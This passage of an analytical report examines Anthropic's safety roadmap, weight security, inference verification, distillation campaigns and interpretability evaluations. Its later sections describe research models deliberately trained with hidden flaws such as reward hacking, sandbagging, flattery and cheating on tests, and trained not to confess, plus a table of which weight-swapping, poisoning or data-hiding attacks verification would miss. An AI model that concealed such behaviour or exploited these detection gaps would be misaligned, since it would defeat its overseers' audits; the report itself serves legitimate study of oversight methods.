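The 2027 aim can't be assessed objectively as worded, because Amodei did not define "reliably" or "most", and "by 2027" could mean the start of the year or the end. The aim is also not among the roadmap's past or present goals. When Anthropic drew up the roadmap, ten months after the essay, it had only moderate confidence of meeting the much less demanding goal. In a sabotage report from the same month, Anthropic called its interpretability investigations "exploratory".

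The policy behind the aim has also changed. Amodei expected interpretability tests to be key to how Anthropic would test and deploy its most capable models, such as those at "AI Safety Level 4", a tier in its policy at the time. Under version 3, Anthropic relies instead on analysis and arguments that make a strong case for safety. Interpretability can contribute to that case, but Anthropic no longer has a fixed tier at which a model would have to pass interpretability tests.

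It is unclear whether the company still expects to reach the aim in 2027. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, writes that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can look inside it. This supports work on interpretability but sets no date. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a response to Amodei's 2025 essay, argues against a view its writer once held, that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards on powerful AI. If this is right, the roadmap's modest goal was the more sensible one, and it is a pity that Anthropic retired it without a clear grade.

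### Whether public goals change what a company does

Anthropic's main argument for the roadmap is that public goals act as a "forcing function". Large safety projects need many departments to work together, and they can conflict with commercial priorities. A public date makes the work harder to put off. The company also hopes other developers will publish their own roadmaps.

It is not clear whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta has published a comparable list of dated safety goals. OpenAI has matched one of Anthropic's pledges. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would also give independent evaluators access like an employee's, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, which gives no date for the change.

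Anthropic's example of a past success is its ASL-3 protections, which guard against weapons misuse and the theft of model weights. But an earlier version of the policy required those protections once a model reached certain capabilities, so they are better evidence for binding rules than for goals the company can revise.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust* that Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic takes the opposite view. Karnofsky thinks specific commitments were a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. He has argued that risk reports are more likely to be honest and complete because they can't block a release, and the same reasoning favours aspirational goals. If admitting a shortfall doesn't stop the company from doing anything, staff have less reason to hide it. The admission about red-teaming fits this account. But when a shortfall doesn't restrict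 the company, there is also less pressure to fix it.

Anthropic doesn't think every project needs a public date. In May it declined to set a new goal on data retention because it expected other internal processes to provide enough pressure. Some of its largest decisions this autumn weren't roadmap goals either, so a company's dated goals may be a poor guide to how much it will give up for safety. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, the company delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, of its next frontier model from November to January. It wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its weights, and it moved more than 100 technical staff away from advancing the models' capabilities. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also reports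 a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

One advantage of the roadmap over such announcements is that its dates were public from the start, so outsiders can at least see when one slips, even if they can't inspect the work. By contrast, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the work begin.

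Critics also question whether these are the right goals. Anthropic chose them partly to prepare for AI that could automate the work of large research teams, which it thought plausible as soon as early 2027. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details*, agreed that the safeguards were worthwhile but objected that they did little about the main danger, that AI research could speed up beyond anyone's control. The October goal on the pace of AI development partly addresses this objection, since Anthropic now accepts that speed could become an important risk. But the goal is to propose a policy for governments, so Anthropic could meet it without slowing down.

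In the November filing described in the previous section, Anthropic counted its threshold for accelerated AI research as met, based on what it expected from future models. By then it had not finished "Eyes on everything", one of the measures it had planned for that stage, and the alignment goal was no longer among its goals. This did not break a promise, because Anthropic had expected to finish only "most" of the goals by the time such AI arrived.

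### The company as its own examiner

Mowshowitz objects more broadly that Anthropic itself decides whether it has made a good enough argument. He adds that even readers who trust Anthropic may not want OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI to judge themselves in the same way. Amodei seems to partly agree, writing in his November essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

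Self-grading can still give outsiders information they wouldn't otherwise get. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and reported several lapses, including finishing one round of evaluations three days late and running some evaluations without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It concluded that the lapses posed minimal risk, and its new policy extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. Anthropic gave the plausible reason that rushed evaluations are worse, but it had judged the seriousness of its own missed deadline and then given itself more time.

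Some errors are almost impossible for outside readers to catch. To its credit, Anthropic corrected one such error three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covered the model Claude Mythos Preview. It clarified that its red-teaming had tested one key component of a monitoring system, not the whole system.

Mowshowitz was sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports at first, but writes in *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026* that he was wrong, because Anthropic disclosed a lot of alarming information that it could have kept to itself. He adds that this depends on Anthropic not silently leaving out the worst.

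All of the company's full-time employees can read the unredacted roadmap, as can its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors. Employees also have channels for reporting suspected breaches of the policy. These readers could notice an inflated grade, though most of them work for the company or help govern it.

Anthropic's policy provides for outside review of its risk reports but not of its roadmap grades. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had no objection to how Anthropic presented its evidence, but recommended larger surveys of how staff use its models, with better questions, and additional kinds of evidence. A reviewer with similar access could settle whether Anthropic met the part of its retired goal that it left ungraded by asking for every case in which interpretability changed the verdict of an alignment assessment.

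## What is claimed about protecting model weights and internal systems

Developers publish many test results on how their models behave but very few on how well they protect the weights. One reason is that the results could help attackers. If a company reported that a team hired to test its security had reached its training cluster through a contractor's laptop, attackers could try the same route. Anthropic gives a similar reason for redacting parts of its roadmap, and also cites the need to protect its intellectual property.

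Theft of weights is also hard to detect, because copying a file leaves the original in place and working. A company whose weights were stolen without its knowledge could honestly say that it knows of no theft. Even if a company notices a theft, the public may not hear of it.

The evidence therefore consists mostly of companies' statements about which attackers they expect to stop. The most important detail in each statement is which attackers it excludes.

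### RAND's five security levels

The most commonly cited scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. They define five security levels by the strongest attacker that a company at each level could probably stop from stealing its weights.

| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
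| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

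In 2024, Nevo and colleagues thought that no company could yet reach level 5 and that doing so would need government help. The top levels are also the hardest to test. A company could hire ten professionals to attack its systems for several months, but nobody can run a billion-dollar intelligence operation as a test, so a claim to have reached level 5 would have to rely largely on argument.

### What four developers say

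Anthropic says it hopes and expects its current measures to keep its weights "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft, but that it can't assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. The claim originates in the ASL-3 security standard, which the company first applied in May 2025. That standard covered criminal groups, corporate spies, most employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded the most capable state attackers and "sophisticated insiders", roughly people who have or can request lasting access to the systems that process the weights.

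RAND's level 3 is the closest match to Anthropic's standard, though the standard might not cover a disgruntled engineer with the right access, who would count as a level 3 attacker. Anthropic warns investors about some of the attackers it excluded from the standard. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company's October share-sale filing names nation-states, insiders, people hired under a false identity and employees pressured by outsiders.

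One of the ASL-3 controls limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, though it does not stop someone from carrying them out on a disk. The 671 billion parameters of DeepSeek's V3 model, for example, take up about 670 gigabytes at one byte each. A thief could copy them in 11 minutes at a gigabyte per second, but would need 78 days at 100 kilobytes per second, which gives staff much longer to notice.

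Google DeepMind is the only one of the four to build RAND's levels into its safety framework. In the September 2025 version, it recommended level 2 security for models that reach its first thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons, level 3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and level 4 for models that could automate it. These recommendations don't show which level Google meets. Level 2 is also weak protection for a model that could help with a serious attack, since it isn't meant to stop organised criminals or states. Google has argued that one company's security does much less good if its competitors don't match it, which is a good reason for common standards but a weak one for leaving any particular model exposed.

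OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, lists security controls instead of naming a RAND level. Models with High capability in areas such as cybersecurity must meet a "High" security standard, which includes strict access management, layered defences and regular third-party audits. In cybersecurity, the Critical level means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI had not yet written a security standard for models at the Critical level, but it committed to halting further development of any such model until it had specified one. This is a stronger promise than any in Google's framework, although OpenAI itself writes the standard that would allow development to resume.

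Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 is the least specific. For a model at its critical risk level, Meta said it would stop development, restrict access to a small number of experts and protect the model against theft as far as technically feasible and commercially practicable. It did not specify a class of attacker. Weights that Meta has released don't need protection against theft, because anyone can download them.

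No outsider appears to have published a test that places any of these companies at a particular RAND level. An auditor can confirm that a company follows its access rules, which is useful but does not show that the company could withstand an attack by ten professionals over several months.

Counts of security work are easier to find. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei wrote in his November essay that the company had discovered over 18,000 security flaws in its own systems and repaired them. Other companies were also using AI tools to uncover flaws on this scale, he noted. The number shows that the company looked hard, but without knowing how serious the flaws were or how many remain, an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic is now well protected or started out with unusually weak systems. Older measures, such as the sweeps of offices for hidden surveillance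 devices described in NBC DFW's 2025 article *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*, also show effort but not how well protected the company is.

### Isolated environments

The surest way to prevent remote theft of model weights is to keep them on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the outside. But researchers use the weights all day, and every barrier slows them down. Anthropic set up a mock high-security environment to try to find out how much such barriers slow research.

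Anthropic has changed its mind about isolation at least once. In May 2026, after early discussions, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, it had run workloads in prototype environments to measure the lost productivity and had studied which systems would take longest to change for air-gapped work. It had also begun putting the controls in its inventory into production, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". It did not say how much productivity was lost.

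Mathur reports a further step in November. Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its algorithms. It is also replacing some third-party software with its own, which removes one route attackers could use to get into the company. However, "highly restricted" is weaker than air-gapped, and isolation makes physical security more important, because an attacker who can't get in over the network has more reason to bribe or impersonate someone who can enter the building. Anthropic put off the physical controls in its mock environment, but data-centre security is now on its roadmap.

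### Inference verification

Some attackers may want to change a model instead of stealing it. An intruder could, for example, replace a coding model's weights with a version that plants a flaw whenever it writes a login page. Anthropic's staff would believe they were still using the model they had tested. Inference means running a trained model to get an output, and inference verification checks whether that output came from the approved weights.

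Anthropic first described the goal as "signing" outputs so that it could attribute them to a specific set of weights. In outline, such a system works like this:

1. The company records which weights it has approved and keeps a protected reference copy.
2. When the model produces tokens, the system running it computes a signature from those tokens and a secret key.
3. Any internal system that receives the tokens checks the signature. If someone has altered even one token along the way, the check fails.
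4. A separate checker tests whether the approved weights would have produced those tokens.

The signature shows only that the text hasn't changed since signing. An intruder who had swapped the weights would get valid signatures on bad output, so the fourth step is essential. Anthropic's update doesn't explain how its prototype performs this step. One method is to rerun a sample of requests on the reference copy and compare the results. The results rarely match exactly because different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the checker has to tolerate small differences, but not so much that an attacker's changes could pass as rounding.

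Sampling also limits what the checker catches. If it re-runs a random 1% of outputs and recognises every bad one among them, an attacker who corrupts 300 outputs has a 95% chance of being caught, while one who corrupts a single important output has a 1% chance.

| Attack | Would the system reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Someone swaps or alters the weights in use | Yes, if the checker examines an affected output |
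| Someone changes an output between two internal systems | Yes, the signature fails |
| Someone hides stolen data in the model's outputs before signing | Possibly, if the hidden data makes the tokens differ enough from what the model would have written |
| Someone copies the weights and runs them elsewhere | No |
| Someone poisons the training data before the company approves the weights | No, the poisoned weights are the approved ones |
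| A user jailbreaks the model or trains another model on its answers | No, the outputs are genuine |
| Someone controls both the signing key and the checker | No |

In October Anthropic reported that its prototype runs on production inference and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While building it, the company began signing all its internal token traffic. The signing caught one fault, which Anthropic describes as an extremely rare and benign "integrity glitch".

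This is better evidence than most in this area, because a working system found a discrepancy that nobody had planted. But finding one harmless fault doesn't show how often the system would catch a careful intruder. Anthropic could have a red team swap in slightly altered weights and publish how long the checker took to detect the change, which would reveal little to attackers. The company has also dropped the name "provable inference" because it now thinks it can protect the integrity of the token stream in several ways. That may be sensible engineering, but verifying an output gives a weaker guarantee than proving it.

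### Copying a model through its outputs

A competitor can get some of a model's abilities without access to its weights by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. The resulting model imitates the original but is not an exact copy. Companies also routinely distil their own models to make smaller versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation "illicit" when competitors do it secretly and against the company's terms of service.

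A model's written reasoning is especially valuable for training other models because it shows the steps to an answer as well as the answer. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Anthropic says operators linked to Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning, then used the results to train three generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed those customers Claude's answers.

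To measure the size of a campaign, a developer first has to decide which accounts belong together, then add up their exchanges with the model. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) explains that the Alibaba accounts were identified by the fixed prompt they shared. Anthropic traced another campaign to the Chinese developer MiniMax through request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, then compared the timing with MiniMax's public product plans.

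The table gives Anthropic's figures. The first row comes from its February post, and the others come from Infobae's description of its September threat report.

| Company accused | Exchanges | Period | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax together | Over 16 million, including over 13 million by MiniMax | Up to February 2026 | About 24,000 |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 | Over 3,500 |
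| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 | 5,380, for forwarded requests |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 | Not given |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | June and July 2026 | 273, for one method |

Moonshot and DeepSeek together accounted for about 3 million exchanges in the February figures and over 35 million in September. Some of that increase could come from better detection, and the two sets of figures cover periods that don't match. The number of accounts is an even worse measure of scale, because the February campaigns averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account, while Alibaba's averaged over 40,000.

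Google's threat analysts reported a much smaller case in February 2026, in which one campaign sent more than 100,000 prompts to draw out Gemini's reasoning. Google counted prompts in a single campaign, and each company uses its own methods to find such campaigns, so the smaller number doesn't show that fewer people try to copy Gemini.

Anthropic's counts can miss a lot. SenseTime, another of the accused companies, bought Claude transcripts from data vendors, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. A company that buys transcripts doesn't need its own fraudulent accounts. Activity with varied prompts would also be harder to group together as one campaign than Alibaba's.

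The counts may also include innocent traffic. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes in an issue brief that each method it describes for extracting reasoning also has benign uses. Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude for its own AI research and to build training infrastructure, so some of the Alibaba traffic had a different purpose.

Even an exact count of the copied answers would not show how much the copying helped, because ten thousand well-chosen answers to hard problems could help more than a million routine ones. The changing meaning of "distillation" adds to the difficulty. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that the word once meant a specific technique in which one model learns to match another's full set of probabilities. The practice today is closer to training on synthetic data, which every large developer does to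 some extent. Measuring the gain would require training the same model with and without Claude's outputs and comparing the two, which an outsider can't do without the competitor's training data.

On 8 September, two days before Anthropic released its report, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an alert naming six Chinese developers that they said had mined American models since 2024. Five of the six, as listed by Exame, are among the seven that Anthropic accused. The alert makes it more likely that the practice is real and widespread, but it doesn't confirm Anthropic's numbers, and the agencies may have relied partly on what American companies told them.

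Anthropic also claims progress in stopping distillation. It says the techniques in Fable 5.2 cut the amount of data distillers collected by 90% to 99%, Help Net Security reports. If a campaign as large as Alibaba's shrank in proportion, it would still get 15 million exchanges at 90% but only 1.5 million at 99%. Attackers can also move to a model with weaker protection. Zhipu first went after Fable's cybersecurity abilities, found its defences harder to beat and turned to the older Opus 4.6, according to Infobae. A reduction on one model is therefore an incomplete measure unless the developer also reports how traffic to its other models changed.

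### The delay to Anthropic's next model

Weights exist from the first day of pretraining and become more valuable as it goes on, so a company has to protect a new model before training starts. Anthropic has given this as a main reason for delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027. In a passage included in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Amodei writes that for the next generation "we would require a higher standard of alignment and security" than Anthropic then had. This is an unusually direct admission that Anthropic's existing protection wasn't good enough for what it planned to build.

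Amodei says that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the six-week delay in pretraining. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he would postpone pretraining again if necessary. Some coverage confused this delay with other decisions. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes it as a pause in releasing the latest model. The delay applies to a model that Anthropic had not begun to train. Anthropic separately held back the general release of some models to improve the classifiers that block misuse.

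Anthropic had also disclosed the delay before November, in its October share-sale filing. It had put off pretraining a new base model for more than a month to guard against theft of its weights and intellectual property, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). The company warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and let competitors get ahead. The filing makes the claim more credible because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. Tech Trenches, otherwise scornful of the announcement, accepts for this reason that Anthropic did delay something.

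It is harder to tell how much the delay slowed Anthropic. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Neither reader can settle this without seeing the company's computing schedule.

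The delay gives Anthropic time to move work into its restricted clusters and fix more of the flaws it has found. Anthropic will decide whether the weights are safe enough by January, and Tech Trenches objects that the company also sets the standard for "safe enough".

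## Experiments that test interpretability methods

Outsiders can repeat many interpretability experiments, though they can't inspect how well a company guards its weights. Researchers usually run the experiments on open-weight models, such as Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, and publish their code. These models are smaller and weaker than the ones frontier developers sell, so results from one group may not hold for the other.

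Some experiments measure a technical property of an interpretability method, such as how accurately it reproduces a model's internal activity. Others test whether the method helps someone do a job, such as finding a flaw that another team has hidden in a model. Methods have often scored well in the first kind of experiment but helped little in the second.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

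Each layer of a language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. A single number in an activation rarely stands for a single concept, because the model spreads each concept over many numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of features from a large dictionary. The dictionary may hold tens of thousands of features, but researchers usually aim for only 20 to 200 to be active at once.

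Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for SAEs, give the basic design in three equations. With slightly simpler notation, they are:

- Encoder: h = ReLU(Ex + a)
- Decoder: x̂ = Dh + b
- Loss: L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

Here x is the activation. The encoder turns it into h, a list of feature strengths, and the ReLU function sets any negative strength to zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of the activation. Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the offsets a and b to reduce the loss.

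The loss has two parts, the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² and a sparsity penalty λ‖h‖₁. The penalty is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by λ, a number the researcher chooses. A larger λ gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction. Researchers don't specify in advance which concepts the features should represent. After training, they label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it, usually with the help of a language model.

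A low loss does not prove that the features are the concepts the model uses. For example, an infinitely large dictionary could store a separate entry for every activation. It would reconstruct each activation perfectly with a single active feature, but a researcher would learn nothing from it.

The sparsity penalty can also favour a misleading set of features, a problem researchers call feature absorption. Suppose a sentence about a pig activates the concepts "pig" and "mammal", each with strength 1 and in perpendicular directions. Two separate features would add 2 to the penalty (before multiplying by λ). A single feature pointing halfway between them would reproduce the same activation with a strength of √2, about 1.41. Training therefore favours the merged feature, and the "mammal" feature doesn't activate on pigs. A researcher who looked only at the "mammal" feature might wrongly conclude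 that the model doesn't represent pigs as mammals.

Another common measure, loss recovered, tracks how well the model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. Suppose the model's prediction error is normally 2.0, rises to 2.2 with the reconstruction, and rises to 10 when researchers set the activation to zero. The SAE has then recovered 97.5% of the difference between 10 and 2.0. This measure is closer to what people care about, but it still evaluates the reconstruction as a whole, not the meaning of any one feature.

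No one has a list of a real language model's true features to check a sparse autoencoder (SAE) against. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) therefore tests SAEs on artificial activations generated from a chosen set of features. Even in this setting, better reconstruction did not always mean that an SAE had learned the true features. One type of SAE improved its reconstruction by exploiting noise from overlapping features instead.

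### Testing the tests

SAEBench attempted to measure more than reconstruction. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, mainly on the small model Gemma-2-2B, and scored them on eight metrics. One metric, automated interpretability, tests whether a language model can write a description of a feature and then use it to predict which new texts will activate the feature. Another, sparse probing, tests whether one or a few features are enough to recognise a known concept, such as positive sentiment.

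Better reconstruction did not reliably bring better scores on other metrics. The "Matryoshka" design, which learns broad and narrow features together, reconstructed activations a little worse than some rivals but did best on five of the eight metrics. Enlarging the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 features improved reconstruction and made the features easier to describe, but most designs got worse at separating concepts. A developer that reported only reconstruction could therefore show steady progress while its features became less useful for isolating a concept.

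Chanin (2026), who had helped build SAEBench, audited six of its metrics in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and found problems with some of them. He scored the same SAE repeatedly with different random seeds, tracked scores during training, and compared some of the metrics with the known answers in synthetic data.

Two metrics did badly enough that he advises against using them to evaluate SAEs. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has wrongly learned to link, for example, professions with gender, and tests whether deleting a few SAE features removes the bias. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether deleting the features for one category harms only that category's classifier. At some settings, both scores fell during SAE training, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

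The remaining metrics were noisier than researchers had assumed. Chanin compared four similar SAEs, each trained three times, and on several metrics a different SAE scored highest in each of the three rounds. The winner of a single round on those metrics would have been mostly luck. The most reliable metric was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five.

The audit also weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs, which had ranked first on five metrics, including both of those the audit rejected. Some support remains, because another of the five, a causal test called RAVEL, includes one of the few scores that could distinguish between similar SAEs.

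### Changing a feature to see what happens

As in the earlier example of the refusing chatbot, researchers can test whether a feature affects behaviour by changing it and checking whether the model responds as they predicted. RAVEL applies this idea to facts. One of its tasks is to make a model place Paris in Japan while it still completes "People in Paris speak" with "French":

1. Researchers run "Paris" and "Tokyo" through the model and convert both activations into SAE features.
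2. They train a filter that selects which features to copy from Tokyo to Paris.
3. They convert the altered features back into an activation, insert it into the model and let the model complete sentences.
4. They average two scores, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving the others alone.

The second score is needed because copying the model's entire representation of Tokyo into that of Paris would make the model place Paris in Japan, but would also change the language it gives for Paris. Changing one fact while leaving related facts intact is better evidence that the features represent them separately.

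*AxBench* (2025) tested control over whole answers. Wu, Arora and colleagues took lists of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, that other researchers had assigned to SAE features, and tried to make two Gemma models include each concept in their answers to unrelated instructions. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a fluent answer about the bridge that ignores the instruction scores 0.

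They also tested whether each method could detect a concept in a text. The score is the probability that the method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
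| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not applicable |

Difference in means is one of the simplest internal methods. The researcher averages the activations for texts with the concept, subtracts the average for texts without it, and uses the result as the concept's direction. This method beat the SAE at both tasks. For steering, asking the model to include the concept beat every internal method.

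When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the SAE feature for each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so bad feature labels accounted for a large part of the low initial score. But a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so a high score on this test doesn't require much insight into the model. Language models wrote the test texts, which may have made the vocabulary for each concept easy to spot. Choosing features that were better at detection did not improve steering.

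In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer a partial rebuttal. By using supervision to select and label features, they got SAEs to perform almost as well on AxBench as its LoRA reference. That is a big improvement, though LoRA itself was well behind prompting in the original results. Supervision also gives up part of the appeal of SAEs, which is that they might find a concept nobody had thought to look for.

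Steering is an imperfect test of an explanation, because a method can change a model's behaviour effectively without explaining its internals, as prompting does. Steering can also succeed when a researcher has found only part of the mechanism. Karvonen and colleagues point out that amplifying a few key features can change behaviour even when the concept is spread over many others. Switching features off is a stricter test, because the concept disappears only if the researcher has found all the features that carry it.

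### Google DeepMind's negative results

By 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in SAEs and decided to test whether they were useful for a practical task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests disguised with jailbreaks. They wanted a detector that would also work on types of jailbreak it had not been trained on. They expected SAEs to be good at this because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

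The other detector was a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. The team trained both detectors on about 4,000 examples and tested them on nearly 4,000 others from different datasets. The test set included new jailbreaks and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

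The linear probes were almost perfect, even on the new kinds of request. A detector based on a single SAE feature couldn't fit its training data. One that used about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the linear probes on the new requests. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Linear probes also did worse when the team trained them on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, which suggests that the reconstruction was missing relevant information.

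SAEs did help the team discover that the harmful and harmless training examples differed in formatting (for example, in whether they ended with brackets), so a detector could tell them apart without detecting harm. Fixing this probably helped the linear probes too, which makes the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a study of probing presented at ICML 2025, reports similar results from simpler methods for finding faults in datasets. The researchers also found no way of combining SAEs with standard classifiers that consistently beat the classifiers alone.

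Smith and colleagues made basic research on SAEs a lower priority. They argued that if SAEs were a large step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where SAEs beat simple alternatives. They still expected SAEs to help investigate unexplained failures. The team planned instead to study how training changes a model, models deliberately trained to deceive, and models that reason in writing.

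Linear probes have arguably done better since. Smith and colleagues expected that developers could use probes for monitoring that takes little compute, as Google now does with Gemini 4 Argon. This makes practical use of a model's internals, but when a probe flags a dangerous request, developers can't tell from the flag how the model will respond, or why.

### Blind audits

In a blind audit, one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. This measures something close to what a developer wants to know before a release, which is whether auditors would find a hidden flaw in its model. Because the first team planted the flaw, it can check the other teams' answers, which is rarely possible with a real model.

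Marks and colleagues (2025) ran a well-known early audit, probably the one Amodei described in his essay on interpretability. The hidden objective involved reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's answers. Three of four human teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Nobody can repeat such an exercise with the same people once they know the answer.

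Anthropic later planted the same kind of objective in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and released the result so that others could practise on it. In a brief study, simple questioning and prompting did not reveal the objective, but an SAE feature related to reinforcement learning was active. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor et al., 2025) tested whether auditors could identify models that deliberately underperform. According to a summary by Sheshadri and colleagues, access to the models' answers alone was not enough. Both cases suggest that methods that examine a model's internals can be useful when the model conceals something well.

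AuditBench is a much larger test, with 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, or slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on example conversations and others on invented documents that describe the model as having the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

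The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, so the researchers could repeat the audit as often as they liked. The agent could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most versions of the test it had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Type | Success rate |
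|---|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | Prompting | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | Prompting | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with a helper model | Prompting | 51.6% |
| No extra tool | Prompting | 35.5% |
| The same three prompting tools without a helper | Prompting | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Records of conversations from Petri, an automated tester | Prompting | 30.9% |
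| Pushing the model's activations toward honesty | Internal | 22.3% |

The helper model generated many varied prompts and collected the answers, so the agent didn't have to think of good prompts itself. All three prompting tools with a helper did better overall than every internal tool. The internal tools therefore fell far short of Amodei's aim for 2027 of reliably detecting most model problems.

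Internal tools were useful in some cases. When the researchers planted a behaviour with documents and used the weaker training against confession, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. One behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when a user discussed specific laws. In these easier models, the agent found it in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose features pointed it toward regulation. But two of the helper-based prompting tools each helped the agent find it in 15 of 16 attempts.

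The internal tools made the agent slightly worse, on average, on the models with stronger training against confession. The hardest models combined this training with example conversations. The average success rate on them was 22.2%, and no tool of either type beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

A tool can supply good evidence that the agent fails to use. In one case, the hidden behaviour was cheating on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. The SAE produced features about the input format of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. Pushing activations toward honesty made the models report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them. A better agent might get more out of the same tools, so AuditBench measures the tool and the agent together.

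### Are planted flaws too easy to find?

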